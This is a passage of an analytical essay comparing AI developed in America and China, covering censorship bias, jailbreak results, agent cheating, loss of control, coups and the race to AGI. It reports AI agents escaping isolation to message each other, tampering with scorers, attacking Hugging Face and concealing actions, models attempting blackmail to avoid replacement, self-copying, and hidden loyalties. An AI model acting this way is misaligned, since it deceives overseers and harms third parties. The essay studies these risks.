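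Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. A comparison of 37 countries with their own languages found that where the press was less free, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The researchers have since repeated several of these tests on newer models, with similar results.

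*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also reports signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested. As Fortune (2026) notes, none of this shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. The Chinese state published its articles to persuade Chinese readers, and developers collected them along with other text. The regime that matters here is that of the country where people wrote the text, not the developer's or the deployer's.

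### Safeguards and safety practice

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a cyberattack. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around such training. Agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were on average 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work if they ran on the DeepSeek model than if they ran on American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

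CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department, which has an interest in American companies' success, but CAISI has also reported results that favour Chinese companies. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that another Beijing company released in June 2026. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, and it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop working attacks on software. Weak safeguards don't seem to be a fixed feature of Chinese models, since some improved a great deal in under a year.

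Moonshot's next models had a similar record. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in simulations. In October, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed hacking material from the training of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that the new model matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, in three simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't pass the frontier, so Moonshot may have kept its promise, but the model was still very good at hacking even without that material in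 its training.

Chinese law controls the release of AI more tightly than American federal law, which doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Much of the Chinese control concerns political content, but that is changing. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find security flaws.

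American companies publish more about their own models' dangers than Chinese companies do, partly because a California law has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents inside those companies. No Chinese developer took part. The Chinese company Z.ai published no results for its model GLM-5.2 on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking, so the published figures come from the American government.

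Chinese researchers have tested AI models for dangerous behaviour. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents built on an American model, Llama, and a Chinese one, Qwen, could make working copies of themselves when told to. The Llama agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of models from both countries for deception, self-copying and other risks, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines".

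A company's nationality is a poor guide to its safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, graded eight developers' safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies Meta and xAI got a D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. Alibaba, also Chinese, got a D−.

### Agents that cheat

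Models from different countries have more in common when they pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't intend. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of 16 models from several developers in invented office scenarios. In one scenario, the researchers gave each model evidence that an executive planned to replace it, along with information it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement and knew of no such case in real use.

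Much stronger evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

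*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran the agents in separate, closed environments, but on 8 July an agent that couldn't solve its task honestly found a way to leave messages for the others. Agents soon discovered a cheat that worked on every exercise. They wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would fail them for using it, so they spent days trying to disguise the cheat or tamper with the scoring. About 1,200 agents used this message board in a week. Some ended their own runs to learn how the scorer worked and pass the information on. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often because they hoped to learn how to fool the scorer.

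The agents were trying to get a good mark, and they attacked a company unrelated to their task to do so. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigation covered only seven days and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI has said separately that agents had been using such message boards since May.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if this one had happened to it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their task and concealed something. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a Californian institute that has long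 warned about advanced AI, reports that modern agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes after being told not to.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Greenblatt reports that at OpenAI, more than 50 agents posted on the message board within a few hours of the first message. After one agent worked out how to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated files, hundreds of others were using its method within hours. The 1,200 agents' decisions to cheat were therefore not all independent.

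### How training can reward cheating

The usual explanation is that developers everywhere train agents in much the same way. They give a model a task that a computer can mark, such as fixing a program so that it passes tests. The model makes many attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. If the model passes the tests by cheating, training reinforces the cheating just as it would an honest solution.

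In a simple version of this method, the developer keeps only the attempts that pass and trains the next version of the model to imitate them. The odds of cheating are the number of attempts that cheat divided by the number that don't, and each round of training changes them as follows:

new odds of cheating = old odds × (pass rate of cheats ÷ pass rate of honest attempts)

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts and cheats pass 90% of the time. The task is hard, so honest attempts pass only 20% of the time. These numbers are invented. The odds of cheating start at 1/99 and rise by a factor of 4.5 each round.

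| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 81% |

The formula does not depend on the developer's country, but the developer can still influence the result. If better checks catch four out of five cheats that would otherwise have passed, the pass rate for cheats falls from 90% to 18%. Honest attempts then pass slightly more often than cheats, and cheating slowly declines. The checks have to improve as tasks get harder, because honest attempts pass less often on harder tasks. More capable models may also find cheats that the checks miss.

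This explanation fits what the agents wrote about scorers, but it isn't proven for any particular incident. The Decoder reported that, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations into what causes such behaviour.

Censorship can come from the same kind of training. If a Chinese developer trains a model with tests that reward avoiding the subject of Tiananmen Square, the model will learn to avoid it. Developers in different countries reward different political answers, so their models answer political questions differently. But all of these developers want agents that finish tasks, and none can measure perfectly whether an agent has done so.

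### Technology or copying

Similar behaviour in American and Chinese models doesn't prove that the technology causes it, because the developers have copied one another (Galton's problem). Almost all of them use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and they collect much the same text from the web. That text includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers, which might explain some of the blackmail in Anthropic's test.

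Developers also copy through distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company doesn't need access to the stronger model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged in 2025 that DeepSeek had probably used stolen American technology. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial" scale. In November, Reuters reported that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

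Distillation could pass on cheating if the copied answers contain it. It might also pass on less visible traits. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model could acquire another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both had started from the same base model. Chinese and American companies mostly start from different base models.

Cheating seems to come from the training method rather than from copying other models, although copying may help it spread. In 2016 OpenAI trained a small program from scratch to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Its training included no other model's answers and no stories about robots. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased model from a leading developer, which had few stronger models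 to copy.

Distillation doesn't make models politically alike either. The House committee accused DeepSeek of copying American technology and, in the same report, of censoring its answers to comply with Chinese law. If both accusations are true, DeepSeek copied the American models' abilities and then added the Chinese government's restrictions.

"Same effect" is tentatively the best verdict on the tendency to cheat. Most of the detailed evidence comes from American companies, and no outside team has published a comparable investigation of a Chinese developer. China's lack of reported incidents may just mean that its companies disclose less, much as the Soviet Union's official record omitted the explosion at Mayak. We also can't tell from the published data whether agents cheat equally often in both countries.

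### Open weights and the size of the gap

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese, while the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, are American, so researchers often use the gap between open and closed models to measure the gap between the two countries.

The estimates below come from the American and British institutes, the research group Epoch AI and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

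| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models of equal ability | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open with closed models, in hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open with closed models, in hacking | 6–7 months |
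| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best public closed models, overall | About 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some tests its developer hadn't reported than on the ones it had reported, so estimates from well-known public tests may understate the gap. Leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, the gap in hacking seems to have shrunk a little from the 6–10 months that AISI estimated for most of 2025. Raschka's figures show that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

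People who download a model can run it almost independently of its developer. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, without needing Z.ai's service or permission. Anyone else can do the same, and CAISI warns that users who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and cut a customer off, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military unit, but AISI notes that a developer can't recall weights once it has released them.

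A downloaded model retains its developer's choices until someone trains them out. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Users have also overridden American developers' wishes. Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model to gather and process intelligence.

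## Which outcomes of AGI depend on who builds it

Nobody has built AGI yet, so any claim about how its effects depend on the regime is a forecast, which must rely on causal arguments and the effects of earlier technologies. This section compares the United States and China because they have the leading developers. It assesses what AGI would change in each country, not how the two already differ.

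### Loss of control

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that no government can assume it will control AGI, or gain power from it, by building it. Governments that want AGI usually do assume this. Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence. He says such a system either obeys some person or organisation completely or acts on its own judgement. No developer knows how to guarantee complete obedience, or how to make a system care about people rather than behave as if it did. Almost any goal, even a harmless one like making money, gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.

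His later paper, *Control Inversion* (2025), adds that people would struggle to control even a loyal superintelligence. It compares them to a chief executive who lives through one week while the rest of the company lives through 50. The staff can't wait that long for answers, so they have to make most decisions themselves. If the executive insisted on approving everything, a rival company with looser rules would pull ahead. Aguirre expects this kind of competition to push real executives and generals to delegate until all they do is click "yes".

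The paper counts people as in control only if they can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and switch it off. It concludes that the first developer of superintelligence would not keep control for long, if at all. The newsletter Import AI (2025) infers that people could survive the development of superintelligence and still find that they had unintentionally given away their power.

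The comparison with a chief executive doesn't fully support that conclusion. Shareholders understand very little of what a large company does each day, but they can still dismiss its managers or sell it. However, they rely on courts to enforce their rights, and a superintelligence might ignore a court. According to the paper, developers might still be able to control superintelligence if they went slowly and used systems whose behaviour they could prove mathematically, though this would mean reversing nearly all current priorities. If so, it would matter whether America or China was more likely to produce a developer that careful.

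Most research on misalignment comes from Western countries, which is one argument for preferring that America build AGI. In an online debate, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), one contributor asks for the Chinese equivalents of METR, the government testing institutes and the employees who have resigned from American companies over safety. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the American government.) Another argues that Chinese censorship would hide warning signs from the world, as it hid information about the origins of Covid-19. America's lead might also help, because a developer that is well ahead can pause for safety work without falling behind.

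The case for China depends on the Communist Party's fear of rivals. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the party worries that somebody abroad or in its own ranks might use AI to usurp its power. He pointed to a Davos speech in which vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said China should develop the brakes for AI at the same time as the AI. Shih expects the party to place people in every agency and company that uses AGI with the authority to stop it. He is almost certain that DeepSeek already has such a person, because every major Chinese internet company does. A party that cares above all about its own survival has a strong motive to stop a system that might take power, and it doesn't need to persuade voters or investors first.

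But Shih's example of an emergency was AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could control it. An agent that quietly tampered with its own test scores would not cause that kind of emergency. The people able to shut a system down also have to know about its faults, and the Soviet authorities who knew about the RBMK's faults did not properly warn the crews who ran it. In the United States, outside investigators read the transcripts of OpenAI's rogue agents and published what they found, but federal law does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. America seems better at discovering that a system is dangerous, while China seems better placed to stop one it already knows is dangerous.

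The best verdict for now is "same effect", with moderate confidence. Developers in both countries use similar training methods, which seem to teach agents to cheat in both. Some known differences in caution favor one country, and others favor the other. The verdict would be wrong if AGI turned out to be difficult but possible to control. A developer with a long lead and the will to use it for safety work could then greatly reduce the risk, so it would matter enormously which developer built AGI first.

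### Spread of dangerous capabilities

Aguirre also warns that AGI would offer expert help with nuclear, biological and cyber weapons to terrorists and to governments that lack their own experts. They might get this help through the developer's service, or by stealing the model, distilling it, or downloading it if the developer publishes the weights. Since anyone who has the weights can bypass the developer's safeguards, the most important decision is whether to publish the weights.

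The decision to publish a model's weights has varied more between companies than between regimes. Meta published its weights for years, as several Chinese companies do now. The American and Chinese governments could each order their developers to stop. China's order would probably take effect sooner, since an American company could fight the order in court.

The verdict for how many people can use a dangerous capability in a given year is "different size", with moderate confidence. Anyone with enough computing power can use published weights from the day of release, whereas only the developer and anyone who steals the model can use a secret one.

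The difference may disappear over time. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and American secrecy did not keep the bomb from Stalin for long. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws if the AI developer warns the software's maintainers, but too short to build many vaccine factories.

### Citizens' bargaining power

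*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its owner asked. According to the paper, economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Another reason, less visible but possibly more important, is that companies need workers and customers, while states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

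AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply than people would remove this dependence. Companies that insisted on employing people or having them check every decision would lose business to companies that didn't. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, and a strike or boycott would hurt nobody. The government would tax AI companies' profits instead of wages, so it would lose little by neglecting schools or ignoring voters. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, but the AI systems that replaced them might not. Culture would change too, because AI systems could keep spreading ideas that used to die out with the communities they ruined.

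No AI has to plan any of this, and attempts to prevent it may backfire. For example, people who had lost their wages could ask the state for support, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little influence, and a worse one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI companies outbid them.

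Their main historical comparison is with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crackdown makes citizens 10% less productive. If taxes on their work supply 90% of the government's revenue, the crackdown costs it 9% of its total revenue. If oil supplies 90% and those taxes supply 10%, the same crackdown costs it 1%.

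Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. In a 2001 study of 113 states, Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that, in records going back to 1800, countries did not become more autocratic as they came to rely on oil. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil fields from foreign companies and could keep most of the money. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the income, and a state that taxed AI lightly might not become a rentier state, because the companies would have the money.

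AGI looks worse than oil in one respect, because it might also replace the officials and guards that every oil state still needs. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their economies needed educated workers with legal rights. An autocrat with AGI would not need such workers, so countries might no longer become democracies this way.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is a weakness in scenarios that involve social collapse, since data centres need power grids, chip factories and some public order. It matters less for the milder outcome, in which the economy thrives.

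AGI would probably make rulers and employers need ordinary people less, whoever builds it, so the verdict for this outcome is "same effect", with moderate confidence. The change depends on competition and on AI being cheaper than people, and it would also happen in a country that bought its AGI from abroad. Norway is the best evidence against this verdict. Norwegian voters already controlled the state when companies found oil in 1969, and the country has remained a democracy. Citizens who act early might secure a legal share of AI's profits to replace the leverage they are about to lose. But a government that no longer needed them would find it easier to change the law later.

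### Repression

Surveillance software already seems to help China's police prevent protests, and democracies also collect more data as the cost falls. AGI could read every message, choose whom to detain and fly the drones that follow them, which would leave fewer people who could refuse to take part.

The deployer's regime matters most here, because a developer has little control over a government that has the model's weights and engineers who can retrain it. Courts, elections and a free press limit what a government does with its equipment, so the verdict is "different size", with moderate confidence. The evidence on spyware also suggests this.

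The difference could shrink, however, because many of these limits depend on individuals. If AI systems had done Edward Snowden's job, for example, perhaps nobody would have exposed the NSA's collection of phone records. Secure dictators have seldom become more tolerant of dissent, although one whom nobody could overthrow would arguably have less reason to punish it. Even if such a dictator allowed free speech, people would probably value it less if it couldn't change anything.

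### Seizure of power by a small group

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the British research organisation Forethought argue that AI could allow a few people to seize power even in an established democracy. Until now, plotters have needed many helpers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

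A simple formula shows why the number of helpers matters:

chance that nobody refuses = (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose each person whose help the plotters need has a 5% chance, an invented figure, of refusing or informing on the others. With 100 helpers, the chance that nobody does either is 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to 60%. This calculation overstates the change because it treats people's decisions as independent. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so an army of thousands may all obey or all desert.

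Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could replace these helpers. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with systems that obey one person. Someone at an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which tests might not reveal. The model could pass that loyalty on when it helped train its successors, some of which might later control an army's weapons. Or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems for a time, giving them the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers.

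They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. They also recommend that governments forbid military AI that is loyal to an individual. Sharing access conflicts with keeping dangerous capabilities secret, because each additional body that has a powerful model is another place someone could steal it from.

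One faction would find it harder to capture a project that answers to a legislature, courts and several companies than one that answers to a single leader. This supports "different size" with moderate confidence, but AGI may well concentrate power more in the democracy. Xi Jinping already dominates China's party, army and state, so China starts with more concentrated power (c in the interaction formula) and AGI could not add much to it. An American president or chief executive who used AGI to seize power would increase its concentration far more.

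The best argument that AGI would have the same effects under any regime is that it could be built in secret. Legislators and judges cannot check a project they don't know about. Even the people plotting to seize power might not benefit, because if they handed an army to AI systems that were secretly misaligned, those systems could keep control of it.

### Military dominance

A state that controlled AGI could design weapons faster, find more flaws in its enemies' software, and run factories and drones with very few people. With a long enough lead, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on all its rivals. Aguirre doubts that it could gain this advantage peacefully. To win, it would have to stop everyone else from building AGI later, and nuclear-armed rivals who expected this would have good reason to steal its system or attack first.

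America was the only state with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. America had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another war. This suggests that an advantage in weapons produces dominance only if the holder is willing to threaten or use force, which depends partly on the regime's aims and internal limits.

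This is the clearest case of "opposite direction", with moderate confidence, as long as the builder stays in control of its AGI. For example, Taiwan would probably be safer from a Chinese invasion if the United States built AGI, and less safe if China did. Who builds it may matter much less to a country that neither power threatens or protects. The main reason to doubt the verdict is Aguirre's argument that if AGI absorbs its builder's power, neither country will end up in charge, whichever one wins.

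### Values and later moral change

Developers' choices already affect what models write about politics. AGI could have far more influence than today's models if it wrote most of what people read, taught their children and trained its own successors. The values of its first developers might then last much longer than those of any broadcaster or newspaper owner.

People who fear a future led by the Chinese Communist Party often worry more about losing the chance to correct its beliefs than about what it believes now. In 1700 many people accepted slavery, which nearly everyone now condemns, so some of today's common moral views are probably wrong too. In an open society, unpopular minorities can argue until they persuade others, as campaigners against slavery did. A party that used AGI to censor such minorities could stop moral progress for centuries. Its subjects might be safe and prosperous,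 but they would never learn which of their moral views were wrong. If the future population were enormous, that loss could matter more than anything the party has done so far.

The historical record is more mixed than this suggests. The Chinese Communist Party outlawed child betrothal and concubinage in 1950, within a year of taking power. Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture, legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, so the obstacle to moral change on the mainland seems to be the government rather than the culture. An American AGI would reflect the choices of one company, or of whichever administration was in office, and those choices would not necessarily represent American society.

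"Different size" is the most defensible verdict, but confidence in it is low. AGI would probably increase any developer's influence over what people believe, though competing developers and legal protection for dissent should limit it. Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture is a reason to doubt this verdict. In an open market, AI systems might compete for attention by finding whatever ideas people can't resist. Even without censorship, an open society could then lose its ability to improve its morals.

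### Sharing of the gains

AGI's income would go first to whoever owned the models and the computers. Everybody else would depend on taxes, dividends or charity.

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* includes a disagreement about which country would share more of the wealth from AGI. One contributor expects China to share more, since American wages have stagnated for about fifty years while the rich have gained from rising productivity. Another replies that although Xi has campaigned against inequality and corruption, he also opposes "welfarism", and in a slump he prefers investing in industry to helping households spend more. This contributor adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has long supported a universal basic income, and that American voters who lost their jobs to AI could elect a government with a completely different economic policy. The argument about voters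 is the strongest, but it assumes that they would still have power over the government.

Oil states vary widely in how they share their wealth. Norway keeps its oil wealth in a public fund worth about $2 trillion. In Equatorial Guinea, one family has ruled since independence in 1968 and has become very rich, while many people remain poor. But some autocracies do share the money. Kuwait's monarchy gives its citizens free healthcare and secure government jobs, although most residents are foreigners who don't receive the same benefits.

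Within the developer's own country, the verdict is "different size", with moderate confidence, though it is unclear whether America or China would share more. For everyone else, it may be closer to "same effect". About four in five people live outside both countries, and whoever builds AGI, they are in much the same position as Kuwait's foreign workers because they can't vote in American elections or join the Chinese Communist Party.

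### Regimes that may not last

The Chinese and American regimes can both change, although the moral case against a Chinese-led future and Shih's case for Chinese caution treat them as fixed. China's leaders abandoned much of Mao's programme within a few years of his death in 1976. They limited presidents to two terms in 1982 and removed the limit in 2018. One election can change American policy. Shih also thinks it matters which official oversees AI. He puts Ding in at least the top quarter of the senior leadership for that job, but says Xi has promoted others because he trusts them, even though they are not very good.

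Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether AGI would make regimes harder to change. Suppose that a regime has a 2% chance of falling in any year. It then has a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. If AGI reduces the yearly chance to 0.1%, the regime has a 97% chance of lasting that long. (These numbers are invented.)

If regimes remain as fragile as they are now, the objection is a good one, because a later government could lift the censorship or share out the money, and the builder's regime would matter only for a while. But if AGI entrenches whoever has it, the regime's past changes are little reason to expect more, and these outcomes depend on who governs in the few years when AGI arrives. Nobody can be sure who that will be. An American lead would belong to whichever administration was in office, and elections make that harder to predict than who will be leading China. In either case,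 the objection doesn't change the conclusion about loss of control, because no later government could regain control.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind many of these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They treat inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to change how they work as separate steps. American factories took roughly forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff. Hospitals, banks and armies also have good reason to adopt AI slowly, since their mistakes can be disastrous.

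Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. People are powerful because of their tools, laws and organisations, and they can decide how much of that power to give an AI system. Companies already control dangerous machinery and unreliable employees with audits, alarms, limited permissions and emergency stops. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to consist of supervising AI in these ways. They think attempts to keep AI in a few trusted hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, such as email filters and software security.

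On this view, institutions decide most of the eight outcomes. Loss of control becomes an ordinary safety problem, which well-regulated countries handle better, so the verdict on it changes to "different size". Workers lose their bargaining power slowly enough for voters to respond. No country gains a decisive advantage, because rivals adopt the technology at about the same pace. Who deploys the AI also matters much more than who develops it, since a country with good courts and regulators could use foreign AI safely and a country without them could do harm with its own.

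Much of the evidence from surveillance supports this view, since cameras and spyware from the same suppliers affected people differently in different countries. The view is less convincing on loss of control, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect people from a system that causes harm before anybody has adopted it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The comparison with electricity may fail for AGI too, because AGI could plan and carry out much of the reorganisation that factories had to work out for themselves after buying motors. Competition could also force faster adoption, as it did in Japan after 1853, if armies that adopted AI quickly began to defeat those that didn't.

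### The eight outcomes compared

The verdicts on military dominance, values and the sharing of gains assume that people keep control of AGI.

| Outcome | What could change it | Verdict | Confidence | Best argument against the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The developer's caution, and its ability to detect and stop a dangerous system | Same effect | Moderate | A careful developer with a long lead might succeed where others fail |
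| Spread of dangerous capabilities | Whether the developer publishes the weights and protects them from theft | Different size | Moderate | Rivals catch up within months, so secrecy only delays the spread |
| Citizens' bargaining power | Whether citizens secure a share of AI's profits early | Same effect | Moderate | Norway remained a democracy after it found oil |
| Repression | Courts, elections and a free press where governments use AGI | Different size | Moderate | AGI may replace the people who leak secrets or refuse orders |
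| Seizure of power by a small group | How many independent bodies can inspect and use the strongest systems | Different size | Moderate | A secret project can escape its overseers in a democracy too |
| Military dominance | Which side the builder is on, and its willingness to use force | Opposite direction | Moderate | AGI may take power from its builder as well as from rivals |
| Values and later moral change | Freedom to dissent and the number of competing developers | Different size | Low | Competition for attention could stop moral progress without censorship |
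| Sharing of the gains | Voters' power, and who owns the models and computers | Different size | Moderate | Most of the world's people have no say in either country |

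## The argument for racing to AGI, 2014 to December 2026

Some people now argue for building AGI before China does, as physicists who feared a German bomb argued for building one before Hitler could. Racing makes sense only if the benefit of being first outweighs any increase in the risk of losing control of AGI. That risk is probably similar whichever country builds it.

### From Bostrom to Anthropic's scenarios

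The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the central idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project only a few months ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He favoured collaboration over racing because he feared that rivals would neglect safety to save time.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a foundation that paid for much early research on AI safety, described two ways of thinking about powerful AI in the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building it too fast, so countries should coordinate and slow down. In the "competition" frame, the most important question is which government or company builds it first. Karnofsky took both seriously but expected people to overrate competition, because beating villains is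 more exciting than avoiding a shared disaster, people are too confident about who the villains are, and speeding up AI pays well. He also described a mixed view, in which a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it has time to be careful later.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the mixed view in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. He argued that a healthy American lead would give developers time to work on safety at the most dangerous moment and let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In October 2024, Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies build a lead, partly by denying chips to their adversaries, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. In November,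 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI, and in July 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, so American AI is 12–24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that such a close contest would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. The company has a commercial interest in these restrictions on China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

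### Someone will build AGI soon

This premise contains a claim about the technology and another about the rival. The first has become harder to dispute. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect it within a decade. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

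The claim that the rival is racing is weaker. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many developers published their weights. This is not what we would expect in a real race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. It cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge and concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from people associated with the United States.

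However, a Chinese company could build AGI for profit without any government plan to dominate the world. The best Chinese models are only months behind, and refusing to build a technology seldom delays it for long when many others are working on it. The premise is sound if it means that somebody will build AGI, but it doesn't follow that China would speed ahead if America slowed down. A developer that relies on copying the leader may slow down when the leader does, at least until it learns to make advances of its own.

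### Being first brings lasting power

Suppose AGI makes research ten times faster. A country with a six-month lead could then make five years of ordinary progress before its rival built AGI. Aschenbrenner expected this kind of lead to become a military advantage.

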